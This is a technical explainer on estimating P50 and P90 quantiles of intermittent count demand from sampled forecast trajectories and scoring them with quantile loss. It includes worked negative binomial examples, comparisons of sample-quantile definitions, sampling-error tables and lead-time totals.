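# Scoring probabilistic count forecasts with P50 and P90 quantile losses from sampled trajectories

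## Count demand, forecast distributions and sampled trajectories

A demand forecast for a single product estimates how many units customers will ask for in a future day, week or month. This count is usually zero for a slow-selling product. No single number describes such demand well, so forecasters often give a probability for every possible count. They then take the median (P50) and the 90th percentile (P90) of this distribution and score both against the actual demand with a penalty called the quantile loss. Many models estimate the probabilities by simulating hundreds of possible futures and using the share in which an outcome occurs as its probability.

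### Mostly zeros, with a long upper tail

A large shop's total sales look smooth from day to day, but daily sales of a single product are uneven because they come from separate orders with gaps between them. Forecasters call demand intermittent when many periods of zero demand separate the positive ones.

Demand data can consist mostly of zeros. *Approximate Bayesian Inference in Linear State Space Models for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (Seeger, Rangapuram and colleagues, 2017) reports the share of zeros in three data sets: 54% of monthly figures for American car parts, 46% of daily figures for a selection of fast and medium-selling Amazon products, and 83% when that selection was expanded to about 535,000 products by adding slower sellers. Walmart's daily sales in the M5 forecasting competition are similar, with an average gap of 6.2 days between days with a sale, according to *Intermittent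 time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026).

When demand occurs, it is mostly small, with an occasional burst. Snyder, Ord and Beaumont (2010), in *Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items*, studied a set of car parts that sold about once every five months. The average positive demand was 2.1 units, but the variance of demand averaged 2.3 times its mean, which suggests that customers occasionally wanted many more than two units.

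A central value is a poor guide to how much of such a product to stock. If demand is zero on most days, the median is zero, and a shop that stocked to the median would hold nothing and miss every sale. The mean may be 0.4 units, but a shop can only stock whole units. The shop needs to know how much stock would cover demand on nearly all days, which is a high quantile. The median is still useful because a high quantile alone doesn't describe demand on an ordinary day.

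### The forecast distribution and the example item

A model's forecast distribution gives the probability of each possible count in a future period. $F(k)$ is the probability that demand is $k$ or less, and the quantile at level ρ is the smallest $k$ for which $F(k)$ is at least ρ. The definition takes the smallest such $k$ because $F$ rises in jumps when demand is a count, and usually no $k$ gives a value of exactly 0.9.

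The simplest distribution for counts is the Poisson. It arises when orders come in independently at a steady average rate λ and every order is for one unit:

$$P(Y=k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The variance of a Poisson distribution always equals its mean, which is too little spread for most of the products above. *Switch-Hurdle* (2026), which presents a neural network for retail demand, rejects the Poisson because it understates the uncertainty.

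The usual replacement is the negative binomial. As Snyder and colleagues explain, it follows from relaxing one assumption. Orders still arrive as a Poisson process, but the size of each order is random too, with one unit the commonest size and larger sizes steadily rarer (a logarithmic series distribution). With mean μ and size parameter $r$, total demand then has probabilities

$$P(Y=k) = \frac{\Gamma(k+r)}{\Gamma(r)\,k!}\left(\frac{r}{r+\mu}\right)^{r}\left(\frac{\mu}{r+\mu}\right)^{k}$$

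where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The variance is $\mu + \mu^2/r$. A small $r$ means bursty demand, and as $r$ grows the distribution approaches the Poisson. Many papers use α = 1/$r$ instead, so that the variance reads $\mu + \alpha\mu^2$.

The example item is an invented product whose daily demand is negative binomial with μ = 0.4 and $r$ = 0.2. The ratio $r/(r+\mu)$ is one third, so the probability of no demand is $(1/3)^{0.2}$ = 0.803. The probability of selling one unit is $0.803 \times 0.2 \times 2/3$ = 0.107. The item receives about 0.22 orders a day, averaging 1.8 units each.

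| Count k | Probability of k | F(k) | F(k) for a Poisson with the same mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.670 |
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.910 | 0.938 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.953 | 0.992 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.974 | 0.999 |

The item's mean is 0.4. Its median is 0 because $F(0)$ exceeds 0.5, and its P90 is 1 because $F(0)$ is below 0.9 and $F(1)$ is just above it. Its share of zeros, 80%, is close to that of the larger Amazon set. The last column shows that two quantiles can miss a large difference in the upper tail. The Poisson has the same median and P90 as the negative binomial, but its probability of demand of four or more on a given day is about 1 in 1,300, compared with 1 in 38 for the negative binomial.

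The negative binomial can have only one peak, but demand for some products has two, one at zero and another at the usual order size. Damato and colleagues therefore also tried a hurdle distribution, which sets the probability of nonzero demand separately from the distribution of the size of that demand.

### How a model draws a trajectory

A stock order usually has to last for several periods, so a forecast must reach further than tomorrow. Here many models run into a difficulty. If the mean moves with recent sales, as it does in most useful models, then the distribution for the day after tomorrow depends on what happens tomorrow. Snyder and colleagues point out that for such models a formula exists only for the first future period. The way round it is to simulate:

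1. Fit the model to past demand. It now gives a distribution for the next period.
2. Draw one count at random from that distribution. One method is to pick a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and take the smallest $k$ with $F(k)$ at least $u$. For the example item, $u$ = 0.62 gives 0 and $u$ = 0.93 gives 2.
3. Append the drawn count to the history as though it had really occurred, and compute the distribution for the following period.
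4. Draw again, and carry on to the end of the forecast horizon. The resulting string of counts is one trajectory.
5. Return to the end of the real history and repeat.

Snyder and colleagues work through an example with a Poisson model whose mean after each month becomes 0.9 times the old mean plus 0.1 times the latest demand. The mean starts at 0.75 and the first draw is 0, so the mean falls to 0.675. The second draw is 2, which raises the mean to 0.8075, and the third draw is 1. The trajectory is 0, 2, 1, and total demand over the three months is 3. Because each draw feeds back into the mean, a first draw of 3 would have raised it to 0.975 and made later sales more likely.

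DeepAR (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017), the best-known neural network of this kind, follows the same steps on a larger scale. It trains one network on all the products in a data set. At each step the network takes in the previous count, along with facts such as the week of the year, and outputs the μ and α of a negative binomial. The model of Seeger and colleagues instead links the periods through a hidden level of demand that drifts at random. Each trajectory gets its own drifting level, and the counts are drawn from that level without being fed back into the model.

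The number of sampled trajectories depends largely on how much computation they require. Snyder and colleagues drew 100,000 from their small models, Salinas and colleagues drew 200 from DeepAR, and Seeger and colleagues drew 100. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that the lower numbers are acceptable on average. Its measures of how well forecast probabilities matched observed frequencies stabilized at about 100 samples, and increasing to 500 changed them by at most 0.002. These results are averages over many series, and the P90 for a single slow-selling product can be less stable.

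### Models that need no simulation

Some models give a formula for the distribution of demand in every period. The example item is the simplest case, because each day has the same distribution regardless of what happened on earlier days, so the table above gives the exact P90 for any future day. Some neural networks do something similar for changing demand. TiDE, for instance, outputs the distribution parameters for all future periods at once.

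Networks that don't sample step by step seem to lose little accuracy when each period is scored separately. Damato and colleagues compared both kinds of network on more than 40,000 intermittent series. TiDE was generally more accurate than DeepAR and PatchTST, which sample step by step, and it took less computation to run.

Separate distributions for each period don't show how demand in one period depends on demand in another. The example item has no demand on 80.3% of days. If days are independent, the probability of no demand on two given consecutive days is 0.803², or 64%. If a day without demand were always followed by another, the probability would be 80%, with the same distribution for each day. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that infinitely many joint distributions share the same per-period distributions but give different distributions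 for runs and totals. Trajectories can be converted into per-period distributions without further assumptions, but converting per-period distributions into trajectories requires an assumption about dependence.

Salinas and colleagues took DeepAR's sampled trajectories for Amazon products and shuffled each week's counts among them. This kept every weekly distribution the same but removed the dependence between weeks. For demand summed over a longer span, the forecast probabilities then matched the observed frequencies less well, and the quantile loss at level 0.9 rose by 10%.

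### Where P50 and P90 came from

The practice of reporting these two levels spread from a series of papers by Amazon's forecasting researchers. The first was *Bayesian Intermittent Demand Forecasting for Large Inventories* (Seeger, Salinas and Flunkert, 2016), which the DeepAR paper credits with the measure. The 2017 paper by Seeger and colleagues defined "P50 risk" and "P90 risk" as average quantile losses. It justified the choice briefly, stating that P50 risk is the mean absolute error and that the 0.9 quantile is often relevant for automated ordering. The DeepAR paper kept both measures but called them 0.5-risk and 0.9-risk. In 2021 Türkmen and colleagues also used them for deep renewal processes, which model the gaps between demands.

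The same reasoning applies to quantile levels other than 0.9. A shop that wants to run out on only one day in a hundred needs the 0.99 quantile, which is 5 units for the example item, compared with 1 unit at 0.9. Damato and colleagues score five levels, from 0.5 to 0.99.

### Which current models still sample

Since 2024, much of the progress in forecasting has come from time series foundation models, large networks that learn from many collections of series and then forecast a new series without retraining. Early models often sampled their forecasts. The original Chronos turned a series into tokens, as a language model does with text, and generated trajectories token by token. Its successor, Chronos-2, directly outputs 21 quantiles for each period, according to the survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026). The survey also lists TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TempoPFN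 as quantile models, and Sundial as a model that still generates samples.

The monitoring company Datadog made a similar change to its Toto family of models. The first version forecast one stretch of the future at a time and fed each stretch back in, while the second forecasts the whole horizon in a single pass and outputs quantiles. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) calls quantile outputs standard among leading models. The Mistral AI models described in *Timestral* (2026), which lead three major benchmarks as of October 2026, also output quantiles.

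One practical reason is that drawing many trajectories multiplies the computation. Another is that a model that takes its own output as input can compound its errors, as *Timestral* notes. Toto's developers also found that the distribution in their first version became unstable in training when predictions came close to zero, a problem familiar to anyone who works with intermittent data.

Switching from sampled trajectories to direct quantile outputs loses nothing if only single-period P50 and P90 are needed. Toto 2.0, for example, outputs quantiles at levels 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, including both. But a stock order that must cover several periods depends on the joint distribution of demand across them, which separate quantiles for each period don't provide. *t0* (2026), which describes another quantile model, lists the lack of a joint distribution as one of its limitations. *PathFM*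 (2026) addresses the same gap with a model that generates complete future paths quickly, so frontier work still uses sampling.

It is also unclear how far the leaderboards apply to slow-selling products. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026) notes that the benchmarks used to rank foundation models consist mainly of smooth series, with little spare-parts demand. Work on intermittent demand has relied more on count distributions and simulation. *fable.intermittent* (2026) benchmarks negative binomial and hurdle models. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) includes two methods that build each forecast by resampling a product's own sales history 1,000 times, without fitting a distribution.

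## Taking the median, the 90th percentile and the mean from trajectories

Trajectories form a table with one row for each simulated future and one column for each period. A forecast for a single period uses only that period's column:

1. Collect the $n$ sampled counts in the column.
2. Sort them from smallest to largest.
3. For P50, read the count at position $0.5n$, rounding the position up if it is not whole.
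4. For P90, read the count at position $0.9n$, rounding up in the same way.
5. For the mean, add up the counts and divide by $n$.

Suppose ten trajectories of the example item give these sorted counts for one day: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 4. P50 is the fifth count, which is 0, and P90 is the ninth, which is 1. The mean is 5/10 = 0.5. The item's exact P50, P90 and mean are 0, 1 and 0.4.

Steps 3 and 4 apply the usual definition of a quantile, using the share of sampled counts at or below $k$ as an estimate of $F(k)$. Eight of the ten counts are 0 and nine are 1 or less, so the share first reaches 0.9 at $k$ = 1, which is the 90th percentile. The mean needs no sorting and is the summary to use if squared error is the scoring rule.

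Forecasting libraries wrap these steps in a function. *GluonTS* (Alexandrov, Benidis and colleagues, 2019) describes a Python library in which a forecast object holds the trajectories, 1,000 in the paper's example. Its `.quantile` method returns the estimate for a chosen level and period. Models that output quantiles directly produce a different kind of object with the same method, so one piece of evaluation code can score both.

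### Whole-number and interpolated quantiles

Other software may give a different P90 for the same ten counts, because statisticians have never settled on one definition of a sample quantile. Rob Hyndman and Yanan Fan compared nine in 1996, and most packages now number them as those two did. The manual page for R Project's *quantile* function gives their common form, a weighted average of two neighbours in the sorted list:

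$$Q(\rho) = (1-\gamma)\,x_{(j)} + \gamma\,x_{(j+1)}$$

Here $x_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th smallest count. The definitions differ in how they choose the position $j$ and the weight γ.

Type 1 is the procedure above and always returns a count from the sample. Type 7 interpolates between counts, placing the quantile at position $(n-1)\rho + 1$. For ten counts at level 0.9, that position is 9.1, so the quantile is a tenth of the way from the ninth count (1) to the tenth (4), which is 1.3 units. The table applies four of the definitions to the ten counts, with descriptions adapted from Eurostat's *Detailed algorithms*.

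| Type | Description | P90 of the ten counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inverse of the empirical distribution function | 1 |
| 6 | Weibull quantile | 3.7 |
| 7 | Interpolation over $n-1$ equal intervals | 1.3 |
| 8 | Approximately unbiased for the median | 2.9 |

Using only ten trajectories exaggerates the differences. With 100 trajectories of the example item, types 1 and 7 disagree only when exactly ten trajectories have a demand of two or more, which happens about 12% of the time. Type 7 then almost always returns 1.1, while type 1 returns 1. Type 7 can also give a fractional median, such as 0.5 when half the sampled counts are 0 and half are 1.

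Type 7 is the default in both R and NumPy. According to the R manual, Hyndman and Fan themselves recommended type 8, and others have argued for type 6. The default can return a fraction even when all the samples are whole numbers. In an example from the NumPy manual, the median of 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 10 is 3.5.

Type 1 is the better choice for demand counts because it matches the definition of the quantile being estimated. The setting is `type = 1` in R and `method="inverted_cdf"` in NumPy. For ordered categories such as small, medium and large, R allows only types 1 and 3, the two that never average. Type 2 can return a fraction, even though NumPy describes it as discontinuous along with types 1 and 3. It averages two neighbours when the position is exactly whole, and gives 2.5 for the ten counts.

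With type 1 and 100 trajectories, P90 is the 90th smallest value, but a floating-point rounding error could shift the position to 91. Since version 4.5.0, type 1 in R has included a small tolerance to guard against this.

Scoring packages often use the default definition without making this obvious. According to its manual page *as_forecast_quantile*, the R package scoringutils converts samples into quantiles with R's own function, so it interpolates unless the user changes the default. Alexandrov and colleagues don't specify which definition `.quantile` uses. Running any library's function on the ten counts above shows whether it uses type 1, which returns 1, or type 7, which returns 1.3.

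Rounding an interpolated value afterwards is unreliable. Rounding 1.3 to the nearest unit recovers the type 1 answer, but rounding it up, as a cautious stock planner might, gives 2. *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* (Wang, Kang and Petropoulos, 2023) includes a sounder conversion for models that estimate quantiles on a continuous scale. The method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to every past count before fitting, so a count of 1 is spread evenly between 1 and 2. If the fitted quantile of the spread-out demand is $Q$, the count quantile is $Q - 1$ rounded up, so 1.3 becomes 1. Rounding up is correct here because the method builds the continuous scale to match that rule.

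### Sampling error and the number of trajectories

A different random draw of trajectories would give a different P90. For the example item the binomial distribution gives the exact chance of a wrong answer. The item's $F(1)$ is 0.9098, so each trajectory has a probability of 0.0902 of demand of two or more on a given day. With 100 trajectories, the sample P90 exceeds the true value of 1 when fewer than 90 of them have demand of 0 or 1. At least 11 then have demand of two or more. If $X$ is the number that do,

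$$P(X \ge 11) = \sum_{x=11}^{100} \binom{100}{x}\, 0.0902^{x}\; 0.9098^{\,100-x} \approx 0.29$$

The expected value of $X$ is nine, so a value two higher is enough to move the forecast from 1 to 2. The next table repeats the calculation for sample sizes used in practice. The open-source machine learning toolkit AutoGluon draws 250 samples by default in its version of DeepAR.

| Trajectories | Used by | Standard error of the sample share at or below 1 | Chance that the sample P90 is above 1 |
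|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Seeger and colleagues | 0.029 | 0.29 |
| 200 | Salinas and colleagues | 0.020 | 0.27 |
| 250 | AutoGluon | 0.018 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | Wang and colleagues | 0.009 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | Snyder and colleagues | 0.0009 | practically 0 |

Going from 100 trajectories to 250 barely improves the sample P90, because $F(1)$ is only 0.0098 above 0.9 and the share of sampled trajectories at or below 1 must also be at least 0.9. The standard error of that share is $\sqrt{0.9098 \times 0.0902 / n}$, which at 100 trajectories is about three times the gap. Halving it takes four times as many trajectories. The gap equals two standard errors at about 3,400 trajectories, and even then the sample P90 is too high about 2% of the time.

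The P90 is much easier to estimate for a product with the same P90 but a wider gap between $F(1)$ and 0.9. The Poisson product with mean 0.4 also has a P90 of 1, but its $F(1)$ is 0.938, so its sample P90 exceeds 1 only 4% of the time at 100 trajectories and almost never at 1,000. No single number of trajectories is therefore enough for every product in a catalogue. The share of trajectories at or below a count can be used to check whether the sample P90 is stable. If that share is within two standard errors of 0.9 at the chosen count or the count just below, another draw could easily give a different P90.

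The errors for the example item also don't cancel out. At 100 trajectories, the sample P90 is too high 29% of the time and too low less than 1% of the time. Over a thousand such products, the average P90 forecast would be about 1.3 units instead of 1, even though the model has every distribution right. For a product whose $F(1)$ is just below 0.9, the true P90 is 2 and the typical mistake is a forecast of 1. Either mistake adds little to the expected quantile loss, because forecasts of $k$ and $k+1$ have nearly the same expected loss when $F(k)$ is close to 0.9. But a warehouse that ordered the sample P90 for each of the thousand products would hold about 30% more stock than if it ordered the model's true P90.

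The item's sample median is almost certain to be 0, the true median, at any of these sample sizes, because $F(0)$ is 0.803 and a sample of 100 has practically no chance of containing fewer than 50 zeros. The sample mean is less reliable. Daily demand has a variance of 1.2, so the mean of 100 trajectories has a standard error of 0.11, more than a quarter of the true mean of 0.4. At 1,000 trajectories the standard error is 0.035.

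A count model such as DeepAR computes the whole distribution for a step before it draws a count. For a single period, averaging those computed probabilities across trajectories gives a steadier estimate of $F(k)$ than counting the draws, without requiring more trajectories. For the example item, every trajectory has the same distribution, so even a single trajectory gives $F(1) = 0.9098$ and a P90 of 1 with no sampling noise. In DeepAR, the distribution depends on the counts drawn earlier in each trajectory, so averaging reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. The mean can be estimated the same way, by averaging the means of the computed distributions.

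### Lead-time totals

That remedy doesn't extend to demand summed over several periods, for which the model usually has no formula. If a delivery must last two weeks, the planner needs the P90 of the fortnight's total demand, and the steps must come in the right order:

1. Add up the counts along each trajectory over the span, which gives $n$ totals.
2. Sort the totals and read off P50 and P90 as before.

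Salinas et al. and Seeger et al. both define their scores this way, for a span of a given length that starts a given number of periods after the forecast. Seeger et al. exclude out-of-stock days from the actual total, because no sale was possible on those days whatever the demand. For a fair comparison, the forecast total has to exclude the same days.

Adding up the daily quantiles gives a different answer. For the example item, total demand over 14 independent days is again negative binomial, with mean 14 × 0.4 = 5.6 and size parameter 14 × 0.2 = 2.8. Its median is 5 and its P90 is 11. The daily medians add up to 0, although the chance of no demand in the fortnight is under 5%. The daily P90s add up to 14, a stock that would cover the fortnight's demand with a probability of 96% and is three units more than a planner aiming for 90% needs.

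Adding daily quantiles can also underestimate the quantile of the total. At level 0.8, the item's daily quantile is 0 because $F(0)$ is 0.803, so the 14 daily quantiles sum to 0, but the 0.8 quantile of the 14-day total is 9. Of the three statistics, only the mean of the total can be reliably calculated by adding the daily values.

Sampling error also affects totals, but less severely. With 100 trajectories, the sample P90 of the fortnight's total is exactly 11 in only about 37% of draws, but within one unit of 11 in about 86%. An error of one unit matters less on a total of 11 than on a daily forecast of 1.

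Trajectories can also answer questions about timing. In an example from Minimize Regret's blog post *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead*, a firm holds 900 units, waits two months for a delivery and accepts a one-in-ten chance of running out. The post computes the running total along each trajectory and finds the first month in which the P90 of those totals exceeds 900. The firm should order two months before then. To set the order size, the post sums each trajectory over the three months that the delivery must cover and takes the P90 of the sums, which is 554 units. The post simulated the trajectories from the same process that generated the sales history, so the example shows the method at its best, with no model error.

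### Dependence between periods

The figures of 5 and 11 assume that demand on one day is unrelated to demand on the next, but real products often have busy and quiet spells. In a variant of the example item, customers buy single units as a Poisson process, with a daily rate drawn once from a gamma distribution with mean 0.4 and shape 0.2 and then fixed for the whole fortnight. Each day's demand still has exactly the item's negative binomial distribution, but a fortnight now tends to have either many sales or almost none. The fortnight's total is negative binomial with mean 5.6 and size parameter 0.2.

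| Forecast for the 14-day total | Sum of the daily forecasts | Independent days | One rate for the whole fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| P50 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| P90 | 14 | 11 | 17 |

A planner who knows only the daily distributions can't tell whether to stock 11 units or 17. Trajectories contain the missing information if the model has learned how the days depend on each other.

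The shuffling test on DeepAR broke the links between weeks to check whether the model had learned them. For the variant item, such a shuffle would turn the last column above into the one before it, and the P90 of the total would fall from 17 to about 11.

Salinas and colleagues ran the test on weekly sales of 39,700 Amazon products. For each percentile of the forecast, they counted the share of products whose actual demand fell below it, which should equal the percentile. The shuffle necessarily had no effect on forecasts for a single week. For a longer span starting three weeks ahead, the shares moved away from the percentiles and the P90 loss rose by the 10% already mentioned. The paper gives the length of that span as 12 weeks on the chart but nine in the caption. The 10% increase is evidence that DeepAR had learned some real dependence, but it comes from one model and one data set, so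 it is a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere.

DeepAR learns some dependence between weeks, but its large advantage on single weeks did not extend to a long total. On the same products, Salinas and colleagues compared it with the state space model from Amazon's 2016 paper. DeepAR's P90 loss was 43% lower when averaged over 33 single weeks, but 3% higher for the total over 12 weeks starting three weeks ahead.

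Kan, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster*, found similar mismatches with other models. They compared three:

- MQCNN outputs quantiles for each period, and its sampled paths treat the periods as independent.
- DeepAR simulates its paths step by step.
- Their own model, MQF2, generates all the periods of a path together.

Kan and colleagues averaged the quantile loss over nine levels for single periods. For totals they used the CRPS, which scores a whole forecast distribution and is better when lower. On daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, MQF2's quantile loss was 11% lower than MQCNN's, but its CRPS on totals was 43% lower. On electricity use, DeepAR did better than MQCNN on single periods (0.070 against 0.086) but worse on totals (3,060 against 2,324). Simulating step by step therefore doesn't guarantee better forecasts of totals than assuming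 independence. One possible reason is that errors build up from step to step, a problem MQF2 was designed to avoid.

Kan and colleagues also created 500 artificial series of 24 points with a known pattern of correlation between periods, trained each model on them, and drew 200 paths from each model. The paths from MQCNN had almost no correlation between periods. DeepAR recovered the pattern reasonably well, and MQF2 came closest. None of these data sets consisted of intermittent counts, and they left count distributions to future work.

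### Totals from models that output only quantiles

If a model gives only per-period quantiles, its user has the same problem as the planner with the table above. The quantiles don't specify the dependence between periods, so the user has to get it from outside the forecast. More quantile levels would not help, since the two versions of the item have the same daily quantiles at every level.

One solution is to forecast each total directly. The modeller includes total demand over each span of interest in the training targets, and the network learns quantiles for the two-week total as it does for a single week. This requires no assumption about dependence between weeks, but the forecasts for different spans may contradict each other. For example, the network could forecast a P90 of 12 for next week and 10 for the next two weeks together. No joint distribution allows this, because demand is never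 negative, so the two-week total can't be less than the first week's demand. Dhruv Madeka and colleagues at Amazon, quoted by Minimize Regret, raised this objection in 2018 and worked on turning the quantiles into paths instead.

Manual changes to a forecast also create contradictions. *Distribution free multi horizon forecasting and vending system* (Quenneville-Bélair, Wolff and colleagues) describes an Amazon system that stores quantiles by lead time and span. A user who expects a promotion may raise one quantile without changing those for overlapping periods. The system then uses a linear program, a standard optimization method, to make the quantiles consistent again.

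The alternative is to build trajectories from the per-period quantiles by adding a model of dependence. As of November 2026, the documentation of NeuralForecast, a Python library from the forecasting company Nixtla, includes a function that does this in either of two ways. The first is a Gaussian copula, which builds each path as follows:

1. Draw one number per period from a normal distribution, with correlations between the periods.
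2. Convert each number into a level between 0 and 1, using the normal distribution function.
3. In each period, read off the forecast quantile at that level.

If the correlation between neighbouring periods is high, a path that is high in one period tends to stay high in the next. The second way, the Schaake shuffle, takes its pattern from stretches of the product's history that are as long as the forecast horizon. It draws one value per stretch from each period's forecast. In each period, it then matches the highest draw to the stretch that was highest at that point, the second highest to the second, and so on. The resulting paths have the forecast's quantiles and the historical pattern of highs and lows.

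Both methods leave the per-period quantiles unchanged, so a P50 or P90 loss for single periods can't show whether the added dependence is right. Nixtla recommends also checking the rank correlation between neighbouring periods and the average length of the longest run of periods above their own medians. The tutorial computes both for the simulated paths, for stretches of real history, and for paths with each period shuffled separately, as in the DeepAR test. Paths with realistic dependence should resemble the history and differ from the shuffled set.

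The tutorial uses monthly airline passenger numbers, which are large and never zero. Slow-selling products create two difficulties that such data don't. One is that the Schaake shuffle ranks past values, and many of these would be tied at zero. On any given day, demand would be zero in about 80% of the stretches of history for the example item. A program could only order those ties arbitrarily, which weakens the pattern the shuffle is meant to copy.

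The other difficulty is the upper tail, because building paths requires quantiles at every level from 0 to 1, and a model with nine outputs, such as Toto 2.0, stops at 0.9. For the example item, the 0.9 quantile is 1 unit, but days with two or more units account for 73% of all demand. If a program used the 0.9 quantile for every higher level, no simulated day could exceed one unit. Mean demand over the fortnight would then be at most 2.8 units instead of 5.6, however well the program modelled the dependence between days. A model meant for this use needs either quantiles at levels well above 0.9 or a count distribution to supply the tail.

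## Computing the quantile loss on counts

The quantile loss compares a forecast quantile with the demand that followed. For a forecast $q$ at level ρ and an actual demand $y$, it is

$$L_\rho(y,q)=\begin{cases}2\rho\,(y-q) & \text{if } y>q\\[2pt] 2(1-\rho)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y\le q\end{cases}$$

If a shop had stocked $q$ units, $y-q$ in the first line would be the number of units it was short, and $q-y$ in the second would be the number left over. At ρ = 0.9, each unit short adds 1.8 to the loss and each unit left over adds 0.2. At ρ = 0.5, both add 1, so the loss is the absolute error.

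An exact forecast has zero loss, so either line can include the case $y=q$. Seeger and colleagues put it with the surpluses, as above, while *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* (2021) puts it with the shortages. The two definitions give the same loss even for counts, where exact forecasts are more common than for continuous data.

The factor of 2 makes the loss at level 0.5 equal the absolute error. AutoGluon includes it, but some software leaves it out, which halves every loss. For example, the manual page *Quantile Loss (Quantile Score)* for the Python package `scores` omits it. In the manual's demonstration on random numbers, the median forecasts have a loss of 0.127, so their mean absolute error is 0.254. The factor doesn't change the ratio between two models' losses, so it matters only when someone compares figures from different packages or papers.

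### A ten-day run scored by hand

The example item has a P50 of 0 and a P90 of 1 every day. Suppose actual demand over ten days is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0.

| Actual demand | Number of days | P50 loss per day (forecast 0) | P90 loss per day (forecast 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Average over ten days | | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The P90 losses add up to 5.2, of which 3.6 comes from the one day with a demand of three. The eight days with one unit left over add 1.6 in total, less than the loss of 1.8 for one unit short. If the P90 forecast had been 0 every day, four units would have been short, and the average loss would have been 0.72.

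### Why a quantile has the lowest expected loss

Raising a forecast by one unit has one of two effects on the loss. Take a forecast of $k$ and raise it to $k+1$:

- With probability $F(k)$, demand is $k$ or less. The extra unit is left over, and the loss rises by $2(1-\rho)$.
- With probability $1-F(k)$, demand is $k+1$ or more. The extra unit meets demand that would otherwise have gone short, and the loss falls by $2\rho$.

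The expected change is therefore

$$2(1-\rho)F(k)-2\rho\,(1-F(k)) = 2\,(F(k)-\rho)$$

If the forecast starts at 0 and rises one unit at a time, each step from $k$ to $k+1$ lowers the expected loss as long as $F(k)$ is below ρ. Since $F$ never falls as $k$ rises, no step can lower the loss once $F(k)$ has reached ρ. The expected loss is therefore minimized at the smallest $k$ with $F(k)$ at least ρ, which is the definition of the quantile at level ρ. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution except that mean demand is finite. Rossi, Prestwich and colleagues (2012) give the same argument for a stock order in *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem*, with a general cost per unit short and per unit over.

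The formula also makes the expected losses easy to compute. When the forecast is 0, the shortfall equals the demand, so the expected loss is 2ρ times the mean demand. For the example item at level 0.9, that is 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.720. Each later row of the table adds the change in expected loss to the value in the row above.

| Forecast k | F(k) | Expected P90 loss | Change in P90 loss from one more unit | Expected P50 loss |
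|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.803 | 0.720 | −0.195 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.910 | 0.525 | +0.020 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.545 | +0.105 | 1.825 |
| 3 | 0.974 | 0.650 | +0.147 | 2.730 |

The P90 loss is lowest at 1 and the P50 loss is lowest at 0, as they should be. Even a model that knew the item's probabilities exactly would average losses of 0.525 and 0.400, respectively, because demand is random.

### Fractional forecasts

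Textbook proofs usually treat demand as continuous and use calculus. *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* gives the slope of the expected loss as $F(q)-\rho$ (without the factor 2), and setting it to zero gives the quantile. For counts, the slope is constant between consecutive whole numbers and usually jumps from negative to positive without equalling zero. At level 0.9, the example item's slope jumps from −0.195 between 0 and 1 to +0.020 between 1 and 2.

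The expected loss of a fractional forecast is therefore a linear interpolation between the expected losses of the whole numbers on either side. It is never lower than both, so at least one whole number always minimises the expected loss. For this item, R or NumPy often returns an interpolated P90 of 1.1, which has an expected loss of 0.527, compared with 0.525 for a forecast of 1.

Rounding a fractional forecast in the wrong direction can increase the loss. A forecast of 0.4, the item's mean, has an expected P90 loss of 0.642. Rounding it to the nearest unit gives 0 and raises the loss to 0.720, while rounding up gives 1 and lowers it to 0.525.

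The mean forecast also has an expected P50 loss of 0.642. When the forecast equals the mean, the expected shortage equals the expected surplus. The weights 2ρ and 2(1 − ρ) add up to 2, so the expected loss is twice the expected shortage at every quantile level ρ.

### Ties and near-ties

If $F(k)$ equals ρ exactly, forecasting $k$ and forecasting $k+1$ give the same expected loss. Both are optimal, as is every value between them. *Probabilistic energy forecasting through quantile regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2024) calls this an interval of quantiles and takes the smallest by convention, as the definition used here does.

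Exact ties are rare in a fitted distribution but common in small samples. The step argument also applies to a list of past demands, with the share of days at or below $k$ in place of $F(k)$. In the ten-day run above, nine demands are 1 or less, so the share is exactly 0.9 at both 1 and 2. Constant forecasts of 1, 2 and 3 therefore give the same total P90 loss of 5.2.

The same thing happens with the ten sampled counts of the previous section (eight zeros, a 1 and a 4). The P90s from the four quantile definitions all have an average loss of exactly 0.7 on those counts, so the loss on the sample gives no reason to prefer one definition. Against the item's true distribution they differ a good deal:

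| Sample P90 | Loss on the ten sampled counts | Expected loss on future demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (type 1) | 0.700 | 0.525 |
| 1.3 (type 7) | 0.700 | 0.531 |
| 2.9 (type 8) | 0.700 | 0.640 |
| 3.7 (type 6) | 0.700 | 0.753 |

The type 6 forecast is worse than forecasting zero, which has an expected loss of 0.720. These gaps shrink quickly with more trajectories.

When two counts nearly tie for the P90 forecast, choosing the wrong one adds little expected loss. In the example item, $F(1)$ is 0.910, so forecasting 2 instead of 1 raises the expected loss by only 0.020, or about 4%. Forecasting 0 instead of 1 raises it by 0.195, about ten times as much. With 100 trajectories, all the sampling errors in P90 together raise the expected loss by less than 2%.

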